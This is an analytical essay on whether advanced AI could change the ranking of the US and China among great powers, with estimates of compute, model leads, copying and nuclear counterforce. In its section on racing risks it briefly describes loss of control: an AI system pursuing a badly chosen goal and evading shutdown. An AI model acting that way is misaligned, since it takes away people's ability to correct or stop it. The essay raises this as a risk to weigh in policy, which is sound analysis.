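# How AI capabilities could change the ranking of great powers, and how much risk states should accept in competing for them

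## Great powers, rank and the risks of an AI race

Artificial intelligence (AI) is now a main field of competition between the United States and China, the two countries with the most computing power, capital and trained researchers. American officials have argued that whichever country leads in AI will lead the world, and that the United States therefore must not slow down, although the heads of several of its largest AI companies have asked for a slower pace. The officials' argument claims that AI can decide which states are most powerful, and that leading is worth the danger of hurrying. Both claims depend on terms from international relations that have more than one meaning.

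### Great powers and their order

A great power is a state so strong that every other state has to reckon with it, even those far outside its region. Scholars disagree about what that strength consists of. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), defines a great power as a state that could put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state in the world. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), ranks states by their combined standing in population and territory, resources, economic capacity, military strength, and political stability and competence. Having the best AI models improves a state's standing on some of Waltz's criteria, though the state may still be weak on others. The models count under Mearsheimer's definition only once the armed forces use them or income from them funds the military.

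The great-power hierarchy is the resulting order of states, from strongest to weakest. David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) develops a second sense of "hierarchy", in which one state holds authority over another and can expect it to obey. East Germany took orders from Moscow, for example, whereas India takes none from the United States despite ranking below it by most measures. A state can therefore drop from first place to second without coming under anyone's rule, which is easy to forget when people talk about winning and losing. First place would bring authority over all rivals only in the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on them and keep that position.

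A state's rank depends on how it compares with other states, but most of what people hope for from AI is absolute gain. Suppose state A has 100 units of wealth and state B has 90, and an agreement would give A another 5 units and B another 20. Both would make an absolute gain, but A would make a relative loss, because B would overtake it by 110 units to 105. Now suppose instead that a new technology raises each state's wealth by a tenth, to 110 and 99. A gains twice as much as it would have from the agreement, and the order stays the same. The technology is a marginal gain for A's place among the powers, however welcome it is to A's citizens. A rank-changing capability is one that could move a state up or down the order, or end another state's standing as a great power.

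Scholars have long disputed how much governments should care about relative gains. Robert Powell argued in 1991 that the concern is strong when one state could use its gain to fight the other, and weak when war would be too damaging to be a real option. On that view, the case for guarding a lead in AI depends on how the lead would affect the chance of war between two nuclear-armed states.

Polarity is the number of leading powers. A unipolar world has one, as many scholars said of the 1990s; a bipolar world has two, as in the Cold War; and a multipolar world has several, as Europe did before 1914. Powers can change rank without changing the polarity. If China overtook the United States and both remained far ahead of everyone else, the world would still be bipolar. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the AI world bipolar already, and counts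 forty notable American models in 2024, fifteen Chinese and three European. That claim doesn't settle how many great powers there are, because it covers only one technology.

### Advanced AI and its dangers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. The distinction matters for rank because AGI might help a country roughly as much as adding many skilled workers would, whereas superintelligence might produce weapons or methods that no human workforce could. Segal reports that many AI company leaders expect current methods to keep producing better models, in which case superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. Segal also reports that other researchers are more sceptical.

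A state is racing when it develops AI faster and less safely than it would if it had no rival. For example, it might spend less time testing a model before putting it into use. A country that builds quickly only because the product is useful is not racing. Critics of racing worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A capable system that pursued a badly chosen goal and evaded attempts to shut it down would be enough to cause this, even without malice. Experts' estimates of how likely this is vary widely.

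Racing may also provoke the rival into a preventive attack, which a state makes now to stop another from becoming stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. (A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an attack that the state believes is imminent.) JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of the US-China contest, cites a proposal by two RAND researchers that the United States prepare for an adversary who attacks to disrupt American progress towards AGI.

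### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

The American lead is widest in computing power, or compute. Analysts commonly measure it in H100-equivalents, each equal to the output of one Nvidia H100 AI chip. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put American AI compute at about nine times China's in October. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly seven times in November. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it at roughly 16 times. The gap is probably still growing. Estimates by the research group Epoch AI, cited in Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, show that the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI compute between 2022 and June 2026, and 78% in the last six months of that period. China received less than 10% over the whole period.

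The gap is even wider between individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, at 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei campus will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. China looks stronger when data centres are compared by electrical capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) finds over 24 gigawatts in China and 56 in the United States. But Huawei's chips are less efficient, so data centres that use them get less computing from each gigawatt.

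Chips account for much of the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much less powerful, so Huawei's output would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. The immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and American export controls limit what Huawei can buy or have made abroad. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

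Chinese state media dispute this account. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* cites a China Telecom tender for 5,248 AI servers and a computing centre in Wuxi where 2,000 Chinese-made chips run close to full capacity. These examples are fair evidence that the domestic chips work, but they are too small to show whether China can produce them in volume, and Chinese laboratories still rely on foreign hardware. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 came from remote access, much of it through data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent Chinese companies more than a small amount of compute. It is uncertain whether the department will enforce the rule.

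American AI models are better than Chinese ones, but only by a matter of months. Wang puts the lead at six to nine months. NDTV reported a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading Chinese open-weight models (models anyone may download and run) matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a more dramatic assessment from Stanford University in April. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a small difference in test scores on a given day can still represent half a year of work.

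America's large advantage in compute has given it a lead of only about half a year, partly because Chinese laboratories learn from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if they could not train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American laboratories had already proved, or otherwise follow closely. How long such a lead lasts matters more for rank than its size on any one day.

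Energy is China's strongest input. China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times the American total, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, and it plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, more than the European Union has installed. New American data centres wait for grid connections and transmission lines that can take years to build. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that China's advantage will matter much, because industry consumes almost two-thirds of the country's electricity and spare power cannot make up for a shortage of chips and memory. She is right, judging by the production figures for 2026. The advantage could matter more late in the decade if Chinese memory output grows as Epoch AI expects, because large numbers of inefficient chips need a lot of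 cheap power.

### What each government says it is competing for

When reporters asked President Trump on 13 September 2026 whether AI needed stricter regulation or a slower pace, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Anews, *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China*, 2026). He accepted that the authorities "can put guardrails" on the technology but said that critics were exaggerating its dangers. The day before, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay calling on companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had endorsed it. Later that month, Trump repeated his line at the United Nations, this time about superintelligence, and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Republic World,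 *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’*).

The sentence leaves open what the winner would gain, and American officials have given different answers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in March 2026 that the nation at the forefront of AI would become the leading military power, according to National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy*. JPMorganChase describes the Trump administration's policy as a whole as more commercial, treating American technology companies' sales as a geopolitical asset. It says the Biden administration had assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China reached it first. The risks worth accepting would be very different depending on whether the stakes are a larger share of world markets, military primacy or an irreversible defeat.

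Beijing talks more about putting AI to use. Its 2017 plan for AI set targets by date, and its "AI Plus" initiative aims to put the technology into manufacturing, health care, scientific research, education and government services, as the analyst Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* explains that Beijing expects cheaper models fitted to particular industries to bring returns sooner than frontier models, even if Chinese chips lag. In JPMorganChase's reading, Washington is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and Beijing is betting that wide adoption will matter more. These are rival theories of how to turn a technical lead into wealth, military force or influence.

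The contrast is one of emphasis and is easily overstated. The 2017 plan also set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Segal describes a long-standing policy of moving civilian technology quickly into the Chinese armed forces. China is also not clearly ahead in adoption. It had about five times as many factory robots at work as the United States in 2024, but the surveys that CSIS compares give conflicting results on AI use. One from 2024 found 83% of Chinese organisations using generative AI, against 65% of American ones, while Microsoft's figures from November 2025 show 15.4% of working-age people in China using AI, against 26.3% in the United States.

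Chinese authorities also warn about losing control of AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it must remain controllable. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published that September, treats loss of human control as a danger to guard against. These statements may express real fear, which would give Beijing its own reason for restraint. China may also be making them because it is behind and wants the leading country to slow down. How much each motive matters will affect what talks between the two governments could achieve.

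An adviser who has to judge whether "whoever wins AI wins" justifies a risk must first ask whether the capability in question would change the order of the great powers or make a state richer or better armed without changing its rank. The answer may differ between a means of disarming a nuclear rival, AI research that accelerates itself, and the more familiar uses of AI in cyber operations, autonomous forces and intelligence. The adviser then has to say whether the state stands to lose its independence, its rank, or only some additional wealth or force. The next step is to estimate how much racing adds to the chance of catastrophe, what the state would give up by being cautious, and how much added danger a stake of that kind can justify. Finally, the adviser has to consider how the rival will respond, because it may speed up, attack or agree to slow down, and its choice can overturn an answer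 that looked sound for one country acting alone.

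## How to tell a change of rank from a marginal gain

Judging whether a capability would change a state's rank requires a way to measure rank, and scholars have never agreed on one. Most count resources such as wealth and armed forces, which show roughly what a state could bring to a contest but not how well it would use them. Rankings vary widely with the resources counted. China is already ahead of the United States on one common measure but has less than half of America's strength on another.

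### How scholars measure rank

The simplest measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Comparisons between countries usually adjust GDP for prices, because the same amount of money buys more in China than in the United States. The adjusted figure, called GDP at purchasing power parity, is a good guide to the size of an economy but a poor guide to power when the population is huge and poor. People living near subsistence consume nearly everything they produce, which leaves little for weapons or research.

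The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which political scientists built to study the causes of war, averages a state's shares of the world total on six measures: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) lists CINC results that few experts would accept. The Soviet Union overtakes the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind in technology. China is near parity with the United States in the 1980s, and India ranks third in the world in 2007, far ahead of Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The index does not measure the quality of a country's technology or institutions, and large countries score well on most of its six measures.

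Michael Beckley objected in 2018 that totals of this kind leave out what a big population costs to feed, govern and protect. He proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per head instead.

Two of these measures give very different results on the International Monetary Fund's estimates for 2025. At purchasing power parity, China's GDP was about $41.0 trillion and America's $30.6 trillion, so China had 134% of the American total. GDP per head was about $29,200 in China and $89,600 in the United States, a ratio of 0.33. Beckley's measure multiplies the two ratios, which puts China at 44% of the American level. China scores much lower on this measure because its GDP is divided among about four times as many people. Both results are lower at market exchange rates, with China's GDP at only 63% of America's and its score on Beckley's measure at about 10%. Market rates are the better guide to what a country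 can buy abroad, such as imported chips, while purchasing power parity is better for comparing spending on soldiers' pay and weapons built at home.

Deciding whether China is a great power on these measures requires a threshold, which Lind derives from history. She took the states that scholars recognise as great powers between 1820 and 1990 and expressed each one's resources, decade by decade, as a share of the leading state's (Britain's in the nineteenth century, America's after that). She then looked at the range in which the middle half of them fell. The other measures separated great powers from the rest, but GDP per head did not, because many countries that nobody counts as great powers score just as high.

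| Share of the leading state's total | Median great power | Middle half of great powers | China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 27% | 17–45% | 130% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 15% | 8–28% | 36% |
| Military spending | 48% | 23–105% | 32% |
| Military personnel | 175% | 88–267% | 153% |

Great powers have usually been much weaker than the leader, so Lind concludes that catching up with the United States is the wrong benchmark for China. The Soviet Union kept up a dangerous rivalry for decades with less than half of American GDP. Lind defines a superpower as a state that has some of the greatest capabilities in the world and is far ahead of the next state down. Only the United States and China qualify today. Wealth alone isn't enough. Japan in 1980 scored 32% on Beckley's measure, twice the median for a great power, but spent only 6% as much as the United States on its armed forces.

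By definition, a quarter of the accepted great powers fell below the middle half, so a state that drops below Lind's thresholds may still be a weak great power. The thresholds are still useful for judging how much AI would have to do to change a state's standing. Suppose AI made the American economy grow three percentage points a year faster than China's, an enormous difference by historical standards, while both populations stayed the same. Starting from Lind's figures, the United States would regain first place in price-adjusted GDP after about nine years. It would take about 25 years to push China below the middle range on Beckley's measure, and almost 70 to do so on GDP. A growth advantage of that size could therefore swap first and second place within a decade, but would take a generation or more to end China's standing as a great power. An automated research boom might produce much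 larger differences in growth.

China looks more exposed on military spending, where it is only nine points above the bottom of the middle range. An increase of about 40% in the American budget would push China below that range. But China spends under 2% of its GDP on defence by the estimates Lind uses, compared with the Soviet Union's 12–14%, so it has plenty of room to raise its own spending in response.

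All these measures assume that the ingredients of power stay the same. *National Power After AI* (2021), written by Matthew Daniels and Ben Chang for the Georgetown research centre CSET, warns strategists against that assumption. Daniels and Chang write that many analysts expect AI to make aircraft, businesses and nations perhaps 10% faster and stronger, so that whoever adopts it soonest wins. They object that this picture leaves out the accidents and new weaknesses that come with AI and, more importantly, the way a major innovation changes the value of what states already own. Railways benefited countries rich in the raw materials of steel, and AI that needs a lot of data may favour governments that already watch their citizens closely.

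CINC's steel component illustrates their point. Steel output was a sensible proxy for industrial strength in 1900 but a misleading one by the 1980s, and an index designed today might count AI chips instead. But Daniels and Chang also note that industrialisation unfolded in waves over decades. If AI changes the foundations of power at that speed, rivals will have time to adapt, and a lead of a few months in 2026 may matter little. Their warning is a reason to look beyond improvements to existing tools, but it doesn't show that any particular lead is worth much.

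### Four tests for a capability

Whether a capability could change the order of the great powers depends on four things: how large an advantage it gives; how likely that advantage is to be converted into wealth, military force or influence; how long rivals would take to copy the capability; and whether a cheap countermeasure is available.

The size of a gain has to be judged against the existing gap between states. If AI raised American output by 10% and Chinese output not at all, China's GDP would fall from 130% of America's to 118% on Lind's figures, and its score on Beckley's measure would fall from 36% to 30%. That would be a huge gain for American citizens, but China would still be stronger than most great powers in history. Test scores for AI models are also an incomplete guide to the size of a gain, because a country that can run many more copies of an equally good model can do more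 with it. The United States has at least seven times China's AI compute on the estimates already given. Extra copies help most with work that divides into many separate tasks, such as writing software or searching for drug candidates.

#### Conversion

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that whether a state adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much the armed forces must reorganise. The money depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Reorganising means changing training, structure and career paths. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies did far more to reorganise around carriers and got more out of them in the Second World War. On Horowitz's theory, expensive innovations that fit existing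 organisations favour rich, established powers, while cheap but disruptive ones favour newcomers with fewer habits to unlearn.

AI has some of both features. Training a frontier model costs more than most states can afford, but using one is fairly cheap, so for the United States and China the bigger obstacle is probably organisational. A difference in how quickly their armed forces adopt a model can easily outweigh a short lead in developing it. Suppose American laboratories finish a model in January and Chinese laboratories match it in July. If the American armed forces need two years to build it into their operations and the Chinese forces need one, China will have it in service six months before the United States does.

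Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Ding argues that the technologies that matter most are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries but only after decades of adaptation. In his view, a country rises by spreading these technologies widely through its economy. The usual account is that it rises by inventing a new industry, dominating it, and collecting the profits until others catch up. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, but the United States overtook Britain. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts across American industry, and to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers able to work with them. Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in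 the 1980s, but it did not become the leading economy either.

If AI resembles those technologies, the best model matters less than the number of firms that use a good one well. Beijing is making a similar bet on adoption, though Ding has argued that China is weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Applying his theory to AGI faces a serious objection. Machine tools spread slowly because people had to learn new trades and rebuild factories, and AI that could do most of that work itself might spread much faster. His evidence is therefore stronger for current AI than for the systems that would matter most for rank.

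*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes argues that even then, AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable.

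Stokes lists five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the global information environment, meaning what people around the world read, watch and believe
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- political effects that follow from the rest

Winning the AI race could lower a state's rank as well as raise it. Loss of control over the system could badly damage the country that built it, and political upheaval could also weaken that country. Most discussion of winning concerns growth and weapons.

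Stokes then describes four phases. In the first, both states are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the cusp of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. The case for racing depends on the third phase. If the rival gets AGI within months, the leader has only those months to do something the rival can't later undo. He adds that the phases may blur together, because AGI may not arrive at a single observable moment. That would make it hard for the leader to know when its advantage had begun, and for the rival to know how frightened to be.

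### How long an advantage lasts

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying advanced weapons has become much harder. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's new battleships within a few years, largely with skills its industries already had. A stealth fighter has far more parts that must work together to very fine tolerances, and much of the knowledge needed to build one comes from engineers' experience and isn't recorded in blueprints. Gilli and Gilli judge that China's J-20 still fell short of the American F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage. Lind, by contrast, stresses that China moved quickly from flying MiG-21s to building and flying its own stealth aircraft, and that it doesn't need to match the United States to be a dangerous opponent.

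Unlike a fighter jet, an AI model is stored in a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable chips can run the model as well as its makers can. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies less well to this file than to the factories that make advanced chips, the practical knowledge needed to train the next model, and the military systems that the model has to work with. A rival could therefore get one model quickly and still struggle to produce its successor.

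#### The American lead in months

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China by how long ago the best American models performed as well as the best Chinese models do now. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, used a method from educational testing to estimate this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. The method treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The model's probability of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches one as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, and found that American models had reached DeepSeek's level about eight months earlier.

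DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only about two months. Its estimate differs from CAISI's mainly because they used different tests. DeepSeek reported tests on which its model did well, whereas CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which a company can't prepare for. On one of the non-public tests, which involved rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Overall, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's.

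Most later measurements give a slightly smaller lead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as an American model from the previous December, a gap of six months. On cyber tasks it matched a model from February. Its successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. 80,000 Hours put the general gap at six and a half months in December. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and finds an average gap of only four months since January 2026.

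Other analysts think the lead has gone. The Stanford assessment put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. These percentages can mislead because many tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 95.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 96.4% on one set of mathematics problems, but they scored 41.7% and 78.0% on the private programming test. An average of mainly easy tests will show a tiny gap even if the models are very different at hard work. Estimates in months avoid some of this problem and are easier to compare with the time a state needs to put a model to use.

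Kimi K3, released by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, briefly came close to the frontier in some kinds of work and was the best evidence for the view that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that it beat the top American models in tests of front-end coding, the design of the visible part of websites and apps. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in the government tests described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model never achieved the most serious kind of software attack in 41 attempts, while the best American models achieved it in about half. By September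 it had also dropped from third to ninth in one general ranking as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

The most reasonable estimate for late 2026 is an American lead of six or seven months, with credible figures from four to nine. The trend is unclear. CAISI's data showed the gap widening in the spring, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that an independent index showed it roughly constant, and the British estimates mentioned earlier indicate that it is shrinking. All these figures compare released models, so if American laboratories hold back their best models for longer than Chinese laboratories do, the true lead is larger.

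In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments that weaken safety rules for the sake of speed give up lasting safety for a temporary advantage. As evidence, he cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in 13 months. These percentages have the weakness just described, and they don't show that the American lead has disappeared. By Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. But Abiri is right that the advantage from any single capability is temporary, because Chinese models can usually match a new American capability within a year.

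This helps with a problem Qian encountered in Washington. Several people told her that the United States should extend its lead until it felt safe enough to slow down, but none could say how big a lead would be enough, and policy seemed to assume that a bigger one was always better. How big it needs to be depends on how long conversion takes. Six months may be plenty of time to find and repair weaknesses in one's own software but far too little to reorganise an army.

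#### Copying, theft and open models

Chinese laboratories learn from American ones partly through distillation, which means asking a stronger model a great many questions and training their own model to imitate the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. The same article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half of the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. The Korea Times reported that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive and malicious distillation.

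Mint reports that Bloomberg Intelligence puts less weight on copying and credits China's growing expertise and its skill at adapting models to the hardware available there. Both explanations can be partly true. The estimate of distillation's contribution depends on a calculation of how good Chinese models would be on computing power alone, and that calculation could easily understate Chinese ingenuity.

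Copying also has limits. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at cyber attacks than at other work. The likely reason is that American companies block many requests for help with such attacks, which leaves fewer answers to imitate. If so, the American lead may last longest in the dangerous abilities that matter most to armed forces. Policy could also lengthen that lead. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

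Theft could shorten the lead much more abruptly than distillation, because stolen weights would give the copier the original model rather than an imitation. The public evidence so far concerns know-how more than weights. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while he worked with Chinese companies. Stokes recommends that the United States, for its part, prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Spies can steal files but not a chip industry, so an American lead that depends on secrecy is less secure than one that depends on chips.

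Anyone can download an open-weight model, so no state needs to steal one. Most leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, and American firms build on them. Cursor's coding model, for example, is based on a Chinese one, according to The Decoder. Chinese companies gain users and influence this way, but they lose exclusive possession of a model the day they release it. Once every state can download a capability, it can change their ranking only if it helps some states more than others, which depends on how well each state converts it into power.

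### Countermeasures

A capability can be large, usable and hard to copy, and still achieve little because a rival finds a cheap way to counter it. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped bundles of aluminium strips that filled German radar screens with false echoes. For a time, a defence network that had taken years to build could barely locate the bombers. The British had held the strips back for more than a year because they feared that Germany would copy the idea and use it against them.

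During the American debate over missile defence in the 1980s, Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, argued that a defence was worth building only if adding to it cost less than the extra missiles an enemy would need to beat it. The same comparison works for AI. For example, a state that uses AI to find tanks in satellite images gains little if its rival can fool the system with much cheaper inflatable decoys. Economic advantages are different because, short of sabotage, a country has no way to disrupt its rival's productivity. Its main defence is to adopt the same technology.

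### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would enable its holder to achieve complete world domination. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument that AGI would produce such a lead. According to this argument, AGI would automate most or all labour, large numbers of AGI systems working together would greatly speed up economic and technological progress, and the resulting superiority would become military superiority. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing and doubt that winning would allow complete domination.

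Such an advantage requires an extreme result on all four tests. It must be large enough to overcome every rival at once, even if they form an alliance. The holder must convert it on a very large scale before the others can respond. The advantage must also last, though a short lead might be enough if the holder could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Finally, no rival can have an effective answer, such as the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack.

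America's monopoly on the atomic bomb shows how hard it is for a new capability to change the ranking of great powers. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the bomb, the most destructive weapon ever made. But it built the weapons slowly and had only about 13 in mid-1947. Soviet spies inside the American project helped shorten the monopoly, and the large Soviet army in Europe partly offset the bomb. The bomb added greatly to American power but did not let the United States dictate terms to Moscow. A new capability could do more than the bomb did, but its advocates need to explain which of these obstacles it would remove.

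Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a race needs a finishing line. They point out that nobody speaks of a race for GDP, because no level of GDP ends the contest. If AI can't give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, losing is much less frightening, since the other states together can resist the winner and may later catch up. This is right about domination, but a state could still lose its place among the great powers without anyone dominating the world, as Austria-Hungary did in 1918.

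The following table lists the tests, which apply to any capability. The weakest result matters most, because an advantage that fails one test badly rarely changes the ranking of states, however well it does on the others.

| Test | Question to ask | Marginal gain | Change of rank | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much more could the holder do than its rival, given what each can actually field? | Small compared with the existing distance between the states | Enough to move one state past another, or to end a state's standing as a great power | Enough to overcome all rivals together |
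| Conversion | What would it cost, in money and reorganisation, to turn this into wealth, force or influence? | Pays off in a few tasks, or costs more than existing methods | Spreads through much of the economy or the armed forces | Works at full scale before rivals can respond |
| Duration | How long before rivals build, copy, steal or download it? | Less time than the holder needs to make use of it | Long enough to make use of it and secure the gains | Indefinite, because the holder can stop others from catching up |
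| Countermeasure | What is the cheapest way for a rival to blunt it? | Costs the rival less than the capability costs the holder | Costs the rival more, or takes it many years | None that works, including nuclear retaliation |

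## Could AI remove a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons?

A state has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This allows a weak state to resist a much stronger one. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by RAND. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined great power, but North Korea's own nuclear weapons now make it too dangerous to invade.

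Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the issue can win even if it is poorer. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made the same argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington still can't force Moscow to give way on matters Moscow considers vital.

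A great power needs nuclear weapons as well as size and wealth, so North Korea's arsenal alone doesn't make it one. Mearsheimer's definition requires a great power in the nuclear age to have a deterrent that can survive a nuclear attack. Losing that deterrent would end a rival's standing as a great power more clearly than any other military change. If the United States could destroy all of China's nuclear weapons without suffering retaliation, China would still have its factories and its GDP, but it would have to back down whenever Washington was willing to threaten war.

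*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the removal of a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons a "strategic monopoly". It distinguishes this from "subnuclear dominance", in which AI lets a state subdue its rivals in other ways but leaves their nuclear deterrents intact. A strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage if its holder could disarm every rival and keep them disarmed.

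### The case that arsenals are becoming vulnerable

States have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding or moving them, and keeping many of them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is weakening the first two protections, while cuts since the Cold War have weakened the third. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90% chance today.

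Better guidance accounts for most of that improvement. AI matters more for finding weapons that move or hide. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, says that satellites, drones and ground sensors now watch continuously and collect far more data than human analysts can read, and that AI picks out faint patterns in it. Press thinks no single technology will transform the nuclear balance, but that accurate missiles, better sensors and improved missile defences are much more dangerous together. He and Lieber still believe the strongest countries can keep a survivable force, but they expect weaker nuclear states to struggle, which would widen the gap.

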